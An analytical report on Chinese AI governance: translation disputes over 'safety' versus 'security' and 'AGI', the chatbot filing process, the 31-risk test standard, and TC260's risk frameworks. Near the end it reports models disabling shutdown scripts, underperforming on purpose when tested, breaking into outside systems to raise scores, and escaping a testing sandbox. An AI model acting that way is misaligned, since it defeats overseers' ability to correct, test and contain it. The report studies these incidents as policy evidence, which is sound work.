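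The translators had tried to prevent the more alarming reading. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the analysis they published with the translation, called it an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". They thought its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare. They also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because Chinese officials spend real political capital on such documents. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, cautioned against treating this one plan as the whole of China's strategy. MacroPolo, a China research group that has since closed, pointed out that the plan had a bold goal but no detailed roadmap for reaching it.

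### "Safety" or "security"

The plan's section on oversight includes the instruction 构建人工智能安全监测预警机制. The fifth and sixth characters after the verb, 安全, are *anquan*, so a translator can write either of these:

- Build a monitoring and early-warning system for AI safety.
- Build a monitoring and early-warning system for AI security.

The translation that uses "safety" sounds like a request from an AI company's safety team to watch for systems that fail, deceive people or slip out of control. A cooperation advocate could quote it to show that Beijing already shared Western researchers' worries in 2017. The translation that uses "security" sounds like a job for the Ministry of State Security, and a hawk could quote it to show that Beijing treats AI as a matter of state power. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* draws the same contrast in discussing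 Washington, which has been renaming its own "safety" institutions. Changing "safety" to "security" suggests an advantage over a rival rather than a danger that countries share.

DigiChina's translation used "security". Nine days after it came out, fortyeridania (2017) shared the translators' analysis on LessWrong in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, replied with a new translation of the section and complained that DigiChina's team had used "security" throughout it "instead of trying to figure out what's appropriate based on context". Dai's version uses "safety" in most places but keeps "national security" and "cybersecurity".

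Dai's translation is probably better, though the context partly supports both. The sentence that contains the instruction begins with national security and state secrets, which favours DigiChina's version. The rest of the section is about jobs, ethics, uncertainty, interpretability and testing, which favours Dai's. DigiChina also translates the same four characters, 安全监管, as "security supervision" in this section's heading but "safety supervision" in the passage on global governance, which supports Dai's version.

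None of the translators replied in the thread. The 2018 reposting kept "security" and a misspelling of "protection" that Dai had copied into the thread, so it seems unlikely that anyone had rechecked the text.

In the governance passage, China promised to study shared problems including what DigiChina translates as "robot alienation". David Krueger, who would sit on the Sanders panel nine years later, asked in the same thread what that meant. Dai explained that 异化 usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, but guessed that here it might mean robots developing alien or unaligned values. A friend of Krueger's thought it was about people losing their jobs to robots. Dai searched for the phrase and found few uses outside the plan. If Dai's guess was right, China's cabinet listed something close to loss of control as an international problem in 2017. That would help MIRI far more than a general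 promise to take part.

CSET uses a footnote to explain its translation of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security." In the footnote to the scholars' draft law, the translator explains that the choice was made case by case. The state therefore "assures the safety of AI" in one article, and developers must "protect AI security" in another. Readers who skip the footnote may think the scholars intended a distinction. Often, though, no single English word would work. The Chinese title of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translates the first as "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety."

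In some texts, "security" is an odd translation. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts from a Chinese think tank's "AI Security White Paper" introduces the "security implications" of AI with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the concerns of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English-speaking researchers would call those safety concerns. But changing the word to "safety" would not make Chinese and Western writers mean the same thing by it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that their ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways.

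### "AGI" or "general-purpose AI"

The term 通用人工智能 causes a similar argument. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The first suggests a machine that rivals people, while the last could describe an adaptable chatbot that already exists.

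CSET's translators lean towards the more modest term. In one translation, they used "general purpose AI". In a note to their translation of the scholars' draft law, they chose "general AI" because the draft defines the term as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" and multiple applications, which need not resemble human thought. But the article that the note is attached to reads "general purpose artificial intelligence (AGI)", so anyone who searches the translation for "AGI" will find it and may not read the footnote.

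Two of CSET's own analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, see less of a problem. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that "both sides are talking the same endgame". They said their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, and that many put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also said the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI.

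However, the translators' footnote refers readers to an earlier CSET paper by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues, *China's Advanced AI Research*, which rejected "AGI" as an ambiguous term. The positions may be compatible, since scientists can coin a term for one idea and a ministry can later use it more loosely in a plan.

The translation of 通用人工智能 can decide what a whole article seems to prove. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), Matthew Johnson treated the term as AGI in national plans, city programmes and the names of provincial competitions. He traced the goal back to the 2017 plan, which lists mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能 among its research topics. If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI", many of the same documents describe flexible software for factories and hospitals. Transformer, which set out to debunk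 the story of an AI race, called "general-purpose artificial intelligence" the more direct translation. Both writers chose the translation that supported their case, and neither told readers how contested it was.

China's latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, restarted the argument on a forum. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took its title from the plan's instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A commenter objected that the Chinese term had been in such plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. The poster accepted this, then made the better argument that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the Five-Year Plan, so the phrase carries more weight in the new plan than it did in 2017. The commenter agreed that the phrase was "genuinely ambiguous" but hesitated to conclude anything from a machine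 translation alone.

Sometimes the Chinese text itself shows which English term is meant. A January 2025 article in the *PLA Daily* about the future of war had the English letters "AGI" in its headline. DigiChina's *Lexicon*, a guide to Chinese terms for AI agents, notes that an official think tank's report sometimes printed "AGENT" after the Chinese word. Where a document has neither a definition nor an English gloss, a translator can only choose a term and explain the choice in a note. Whether China is pursuing AGI depends on spending and research as well as on wording.

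### Which documents reach English readers

The share of Chinese AI policy translated into English must be small. CSET's 357 translations in its first three years included Russian documents and covered many subjects besides AI, while Hannas and Chang's team had gone through thousands of Chinese documents on AI alone. Allen found that Chinese government organisations routinely translate and circulate American reports on AI, and urged Washington to do as well with Chinese documents.

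Translations can also arrive late. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* of AI standards includes guidelines that Beijing published in July 2024 and CSET translated fifteen months later. China issued the final version of the ethics review measures in April 2026, but CSET is still translating it, so anyone who cites CSET's English text is citing the earlier draft.

The longest delay may have affected the story of an AI race. CSET translated the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in about September 2022, some six years after Beijing issued it in May 2016. CSET was founded only in 2019, so it could not have translated the plan promptly. But the 2017 plan lists that earlier programme among the things China had already done. To people who began with DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, it looked like the start of a race. If they had also had the 2016 plan,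 it would have looked more like the next step in a campaign to spread digital technology through industry.

The choice of which documents to translate probably tilts the debate, though not always in the same direction. Translators have to guess what their readers will want, and a national plan with a date for leading the world is an easier choice than a city's circular on software subsidies, which helps hawks. But Concordia AI runs a website that collects Chinese experts' views on AI risk, and MIRI took Zeng's remark about humans and ants from there. Someone who relied on that site would think that fear of superintelligence is common in China. A translator can also tilt a single document by publishing excerpts, as DigiChina did with the white paper.

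Some omissions help neither camp. The *PLA Daily* article asked whether people could control AGI at all and how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. The first question would have appealed to cooperation advocates and the second to hawks, but no full English translation appeared for more than a year.

### What machine translation has changed

By 2026, anyone could paste a Chinese regulation into a chatbot and get readable English within a minute. The groups' choice of what to translate therefore mattered less, because nobody had to wait for CSET to decide a document was worth translating. The forum poster quoted the Five-Year Plan in Chinese and linked to a copy on a Chinese government website.

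Chatbot translation helps less with the wording problems. A chatbot will usually pick one meaning of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", without the footnote that CSET would add. A reader can ask for the alternatives, but only if they know the word is ambiguous. A reader who knows this can check a translation without reading Chinese by searching the original for 安全 and seeing which English word appears in each place. In 2017, DigiChina's readers needed Wei Dai to tell them that "safety" and "security" were translations of the same Chinese word.

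Background is harder to get from the text alone. Even a fluent translation of the scholars' draft law would not show that they had no power to enact it. A chatbot also cannot translate a page that a ministry has taken down, so CSET's archived copies remain useful even to people who no longer need its translations.

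## Chinese AI regulations: information control or risk management

Since 2022, Chinese regulators have issued binding rules on one kind of AI service after another. Wong and Fedasiuk quote some of them as evidence of censorship, and MIRI left them out of its list of promising signals. Some China specialists think the rules exist mainly to control what people read and say, while others think regulators have begun using them to manage the risks of AI more generally.

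### From news feeds to companion chatbots

The rule on recommendation algorithms came first, in March 2022. It covers software that picks the next video in a feed, ranks search results or sets the time a courier has to deliver a meal, though it never uses the term "artificial intelligence". According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), companies must "actively transmit positive energy" and be able to adjust lists of hot topics by hand. Users gained the right to turn recommendations off. The rule also protects fair pay and rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and it bans "unreasonable" price discrimination.

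The next rule, which took effect in January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound or video. Companies must label such content, screen requests and results, and remind users to get people's consent before editing their faces or voices. Regulators signed the rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its text already covered chatbots, but its drafters had been thinking about face-swap videos, and the CAC published a new draft rule for generative AI in April 2023.

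The final version of that draft took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", and it also covers privacy, fraud and intellectual property. Since September 2025, a separate rule has required companies to label AI-generated content with visible notices and file metadata (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025).

In spring 2026, regulators turned to subjects that earlier rules had barely covered. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* records that on 20 March the industry ministry and nine other departments adopted the final version of the ethics review measures that CSET had translated in draft. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* describes general, simplified, expert and emergency review procedures, and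 notes that a local review centre may not re-examine its own decisions.

The rule on companion chatbots, in force since 15 July, covers AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through it article by article. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and alert a guardian or emergency contact when a user seems suicidal. They must also send the provincial CAC a safety assessment before launch, and another when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The list of banned content still begins with national security and subversion.

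In May, China issued a separate document on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists the dangers that have worried security researchers, such as stolen passwords, leaked company data and hidden instructions that trick an agent into doing something its user never authorised. But the document on agents is weaker than the other two. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "guidelines", and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates its title as "Implementation Opinions", so it is addressed to officials and probably does not bind companies. It is also part of the AI+ Initiative, so officials have to promote agents as well as regulate them.

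### How Sheehan traced the early rules

Sheehan's papers gave English readers their first detailed account of how China makes such rules. In 2023, Sheehan proposed to "reverse engineer" the rules by starting from the finished text and tracing each term and requirement back through state media, academic writing and corporate lobbying. Sheehan calls the resulting model the "policy funnel". Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials see events in the outside world. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about what to do, and the ministries write the rule. In practice, proposals move back and forth between these stages. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had personally managed the AI rules the way he managed the Zero COVID lockdowns.

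The rule on recommendation algorithms grew out of a Party backlash against ByteDance, whose news app Toutiao used software to choose which stories people saw. The Party wanted to make that choice itself. The Chinese term for "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in state media in 2017, during this backlash.

The protections for couriers had a different origin. In 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into how delivery algorithms put couriers in danger, drawing on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists. It went viral, and advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that it was the reason for the provisions on workers. An engineering manager at a delivery platform said that changing the algorithm then became a top priority. In the same period, the police were detaining the leaders of couriers' strikes.

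The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Its in-house research institute proposed the term in May 2020, complaining that "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology. State media had never used the term before. In January 2022, the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. Tencent's campaign may have backfired, because the company had defined the term broadly to show off the technology's many uses, and the regulators adopted that definition along with the name.

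The courier story is better supported than the Tencent story, because people who helped with the drafting confirmed it. The Tencent story depends on timing and vocabulary, and Sheehan admits that how the term got into the draft "remains a mystery".

Sheehan ranked control of information first among the motives behind the rules, followed by the social and economic effects of AI, and then by China's wish to lead the industry. Setting an example for other countries was only a "nice-to-have". This ranking counts against Wong and Fedasiuk's view that Beijing gains a great deal by spreading its rules abroad. Sheehan argues that a government hoping to impress foreigners would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, which were not a big subject in foreign debates about AI. However, the ranking dates from 2023, and influencing other countries' rules could have become more important to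 Beijing since then.

Sheehan has a mixed record as a forecaster. In the 2023 paper, he expected a national AI law in the years ahead, but two years later Singer and Sheehan reported that Beijing had put it off. He also thought the science ministry might gain influence, but the planning ministry did instead. He did predict a larger role for the industry ministry once regulation moved beyond online content, and that ministry led the ethics measures of 2026.

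### What regulators changed in the 2023 rules

*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) compares the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI with the final version from July. The table lists the main changes they found and the requirement on political content, which stayed.

| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CAC alone | CAC and six other bodies |
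| Scope | Services for "the public", with no definition | Excludes research and in-house use; includes foreign services that people in China can reach |
| Training data | Providers ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers prevent it from recurring within three months | Providers stop it, remove it and report it |
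| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Inspections | Providers describe their data and algorithms | Providers answer fewer questions but hand over the data and algorithms |
| Penalties | Suspension, termination, or fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no mention of fines |
| Political content | Core socialist values | Core socialist values, now for users too |

The regulators relaxed the draft's rules on accuracy, penalties and who had to comply, but not its political requirements. The draft's standard for training data was nearly impossible to meet, because nobody can guarantee that text from millions of websites is true. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* interprets the changes as encouraging AI companies while keeping the Party in control of information.

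Politics may have been the one thing the CAC would not compromise on, but companies also had less reason to ask for changes there. They had been censoring their platforms for years and knew how to do it, whereas nobody knew how to build a chatbot that never made things up. Lobbying against socialist values would also have been an odd risk to take.

Singer and Sheehan attribute the retreat to China's situation at the time. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June, and American chip controls seemed like they might cripple the industry. Scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softer wording, and Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and loosen it when it feels behind.

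For frontier risk, the exemption for research and in-house use is the most important item in the table. A Chinese laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to these rules, because the public never has access to it. The exemption makes sense if regulators are worried about what the public will read, but much less sense if they are worried about theft or loss of control, either of which could happen before launch.

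### How a company files a chatbot

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, is the best public account of what happens when a company in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot. The title refers to a Californian AI safety bill. Bit Wise read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process.

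The company first registers its algorithm with the central CAC, giving its type and purpose and uploading a security self-assessment. Sheehan found from screenshots in the CAC's user manual that the company also has to state which datasets it used and whether they include biometric or personal information. Under the 2022 rule, a company could register up to ten working days after it began offering a service, so the regulators seem to have planned a record of algorithms rather than a system of permits. The lawyers called this step largely a formality.

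A public chatbot then needs a much harder filing, with the provincial office of the CAC. The company submits another batch of documents:

- a security self-assessment
- its agreement with users
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also creates accounts for officials or their contractors to test the chatbot before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

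Once the CAC is satisfied, it adds the chatbot to a public list. The company must display the filing number in its product, and officials stay in touch after launch. A smaller developer that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register locally.

Two years later, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still described a "dual filing" requirement, so the basic structure has lasted, but the details may have changed. Even in 2024, the lawyers contradicted one another on points such as whether the company or the CAC starts the harder filing, and Bit Wise warned that the procedure could change within three months.

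Specialists have disagreed about whether to call this registration a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan thought regulators were in practice treating registration as a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the easier registration. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed had direct experience.

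Most companies that persist probably get their filings accepted. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and Digital Policy Alert counts 796 in total by the end of February 2026. Singer and Sheehan take the faster pace in 2024 as a sign that officials had become confident they could control chatbots' output. It could also mean that companies had learned what officials wanted, or that the CAC was overwhelmed. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough process for riskier models.

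### The 31 risks in the 2025 standard

Companies preparing a filing can consult a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, which CSET translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks that training data and chatbot answers may contain.

| Heading in the standard | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
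| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

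Under the standard's own headings, 8 of the 31 risks are political, but even that count may be too high. Only three of the eight are clearly about protecting the state: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. Others, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, are also restricted in many democracies. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or an accurate report that embarrasses an official, and the last item covers anything else the law prohibits.

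The standard is more political than a count of its categories suggests, because the tests give some categories more weight. A company should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 are on the political heading. The list of blocked keywords gives politics even more weight. It needs at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no minimum for the other 14 risks. A company should also have a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer, and those only have to cover politics and discrimination.

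The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs". It therefore can't pass by refusing to discuss those subjects and has to give acceptable answers.

At least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only 50 on separatism, a chatbot could get all 50 wrong and still score 97.5%, although the CAC seems unlikely to approve it. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may tolerate some mistakes because a chatbot's error about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. The same pass mark would be far too low for questions about biological weapons, where one useful answer in ten could be enough to help an attacker.

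The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An official could stretch "endangering national security" to cover help with a pathogen, but the list does not require companies to test for it. Some requirements outside the list go beyond content. Developers must check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), keep training and public use on separate systems, and add safeguards when a service is for critical infrastructure.

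The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the figures for the test bank are in an appendix marked "for reference". Many of the companies that must meet the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, helped write it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

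The standard also complicates one of Wong and Fedasiuk's examples, a 5% limit on "illegal and negative" information in training data. It has the same limit, but the limit covers more than censorship. The equivalent term in CSET's translation, "illegal and unhealthy", mainly covers 29 of the 31 risks, so a website could fail for having too many pirated novels as well as too many dissident essays.

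The Chinese authors' own English title uses "security" where CSET's translation uses "safety". CSET's translators chose "safety" because they thought the text was mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. "Safety" fits medical errors but is less suited to incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

### Censorship, wider risks or more internet regulation

*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, makes the clearest case that the rules are about censorship. It calls information control a "core design requirement". Three months later, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argued that for Beijing "ideological control and regime security are core to what constitutes 'AI safety'". Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang wrote both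 articles, so they should not count as separate opinions.

Wang's evidence includes the wording of the 2023 rules and a growing number of tests. Chinese models have refused or dodged questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi. European testers found that they gave distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Uganda, a local-language chatbot built on an Alibaba model repeated Beijing's line on China and also toned down criticism of the Ugandan government.

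The tests are good evidence that political controls exist and that some of them remain in exported models. They are weaker evidence that political control is the rules' main purpose, because they cover only political questions. To compare how much effort companies put into different risks, testers would also have to ask about fraud, suicide and nerve agents.

Wang also looks at who is allowed to complain. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national digital identity system would extend state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. In Sheehan's story about couriers, public anger did lead to new protections, but the couriers were complaining about companies rather than the state. Sheehan draws this distinction too, writing that the rules give citizens meaningful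 protection from companies but not from the party-state.

The Carnegie researchers agree with Wang about the importance of information control. Sheehan put it first among the motives, and Singer and Sheehan called it the "paramount priority" of the rules before ChatGPT. They differ from Wang on what officials can later do with the tools. Sheehan compared the algorithm registry to scaffolding, because officials can reuse it for other purposes and learn about the technology as they go. At an early meeting with ByteDance, CAC officials understood so little that the company had to explain its algorithms with metaphors.

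The ethics measures of 2026 are the best example of such reuse. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, and outside experts must review highly autonomous decision-making systems. The algorithm registry, which began with news feeds, now includes a check on autonomous AI. This check is only partly new, because an earlier regulation for all of science already required ethics reviews of autonomous systems that could endanger human life. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* lists both these systems and AI models that can manipulate public opinion.

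The companion rule is also hard to explain as censorship, because a teenager falling in love with a chatbot does not threaten the Party. Wang concedes that Beijing can act quickly against products it considers socially harmful, but stresses that it does so from the top down and on its own terms.

One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an online discussion among China specialists, argues that China and the United States are each regulating AI much as they regulated the internet. China controls the information environment, partly for political repression and partly to deal with "genuine social ills", and it regulates the market. The contributor considers China's rules on generative AI thoughtful but says they "mostly stop short of anticipating" the technology's longer-term results.

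Much of the history supports this. China has long required people to register everything from construction projects to the colour of their cars, and the CAC set up a blockchain register in 2019. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms barred companies from making users addicted, four years before the companion rule. Sun and Zeng point out that the generative AI rules classify chatbot companies as "producers of online information content", a category from a 2019 regulation. A service must make the more demanding filing only if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That test is sensible for a social network, but for an AI model it makes the duty to file depend on the audience rather than on what the model can do.

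But continuity with internet regulation does not explain everything. New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which an adviser to the CAC pointed to, may have helped inspire a Chinese registry of the algorithms companies use. Courts are also making policy that does not derive from internet regulation. A Hangzhou court ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a quality-control supervisor after the company decided that AI could do much of his job.

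Some of the scholars whose ideas feed into regulation would go much further than the current rules. Another contributor to ChinaFile describes a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require providers of AI agents to let users withdraw an agent's authority and shut it down, and would protect employees who report safety problems. Such proposals sometimes influence legislation. A law professor's 2019 draft on personal information bore some resemblance to the law that China passed two years later.

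Wang seems to be right about what matters most when a company files a chatbot. The Carnegie researchers are right that the rules have grown to cover couriers, lonely teenagers and copyright, a wider scope than Wang's argument suggests. Neither Wang nor the Carnegie researchers have shown that the CAC checks chatbots for catastrophic risks before launch. A cooperation advocate can truthfully tell an American audience that China tests chatbots before release, but should add what the known tests are for.

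### Evidence that could decide the question

Enforcement records would support the censorship reading if regulators mostly punish political slips and ignore harm to users, and the wider reading if they suspend companion apps that fail suicidal users. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audited chatbots with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions, which supports Wang's reading. The companion rule will provide a better test because it covers both political and personal harms, so observers can see which ones regulators act on. Its fines are small, from 10,000 yuan up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone comes to harm, so suspensions will be better evidence of regulators' priorities.

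The reasons for unsuccessful filings would be even more useful, but the CAC publishes only the successful ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the main concern, though none could say exactly what officials test. A researcher could ask companies how many rounds they went through and which answers caused trouble, but getting replies would be difficult because the companies will need the CAC's approval again.

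Tests for dangerous capabilities would most clearly distinguish the information-control reading from the risk-management reading. Officials may already run some in private, and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control but is not binding. The strongest evidence for Carnegie's view would be a revised standard that required companies to test whether a chatbot can help with a biological weapon or whether an agent resists being shut down. TC260 posts its standards online, so anyone who reads Chinese could check them for such tests without help from the CAC.

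## Government risk frameworks and leaders' speeches

The dangers missing from the filing standard appear in another TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and suggested countermeasures. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, and China specialists search each one for hints of what the committee's filing standards will require next.

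### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a copy of the official English text from SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

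TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening ceremony of China's Cybersecurity Week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms the date by reprinting a notice from the CAC's WeChat account. Two other sources could suggest an earlier release. Lee supports a sentence about the latest framework with a link to a news report whose web address contains the date 1 September 2026, and the index of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a 10 September brief on the regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI in biology. Both dates precede the release, so the warnings must have come from something else, perhaps a preview.

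| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control | New principle of preventing loss of control; emergency stops | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
| Weapons | Shorter discussion of catastrophic risks | Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Biological risks, according to Lee; autonomous cyber weapons |
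| Open-weight models | Little discussion | Flaws spread to models built on them; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Self-accelerating AI | Self-replication, as a possibility | A sudden leap in intelligence, as a possibility | Recursive self-improvement, as a trend already visible |

In its 2024 framework, TC260 treated loss of control as a remote prospect. The drafters wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A year later, they added a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the first step in that scenario and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. China Daily reported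 that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website, called the change a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

A boxed passage in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes real incidents in which models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, did worse on purpose after noticing a test, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 cites only industry reports and names no company. The Straits Times article mentions two incidents from that summer that roughly fit the description, one American and one Chinese. Escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox of a British government testing institute in August.

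In its boldest sentence, in the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend (自加速态势), in which models improve themselves recursively, and that people need to watch whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. In the 2025 version, TC260 said only that a leap in intelligence might happen. However, TC260 asks here for attention and vigilance and does not limit what anyone may build.

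The big change on weapons came in 2025, when TC260 acknowledged that training gives models knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, warned that terrorists might obtain this knowledge, and told developers to keep sensitive material out of the training data. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that TC260 also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 repeats the call, so the guidelines were apparently still unfinished a year later.

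TC260's treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has also become more specific. In 2025, it proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. Version 3.0 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation. Closed models have opaque rules that outsiders cannot easily audit. The comparison is fair but limited, and it also suits China, because its leading companies release open models while its main rivals keep theirs closed.

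Some entries have little to do with what a Western researcher would call safety. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 lists the risk that countries will use export controls to cut others off from chips and software, though it doesn't name the United States. If Chinese negotiators took this catalogue to talks on AI safety, they could cite it to complain about American chip controls.

### Sheehan and Singer on version 2.0

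A risk framework written for foreign governments would reveal less about future Chinese rules than one written for Chinese officials. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) therefore tried to work out which audience version 2.0 of TC260's framework was meant for. TC260 had issued an official English translation and said that version 1.0 was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests a foreign audience. But the release of version 2.0 suggests a domestic one. TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different and vaguer initiative.

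Their best evidence is that TC260 followed each version of the framework with work on standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use and that China would probably turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

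I find the first conclusion easier to accept than the second, at least for frontier risk.

The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC already cared about. They expected control of political content to remain the top concern, and they judged that China still put development ahead of risk "in both rhetoric and practice". TC260's version 3.0 likewise describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

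State media presented version 3.0 in much the same way. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said that regulators might use it as a benchmark. An official at the CAC's data and technology centre was franker about the gaps, saying in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

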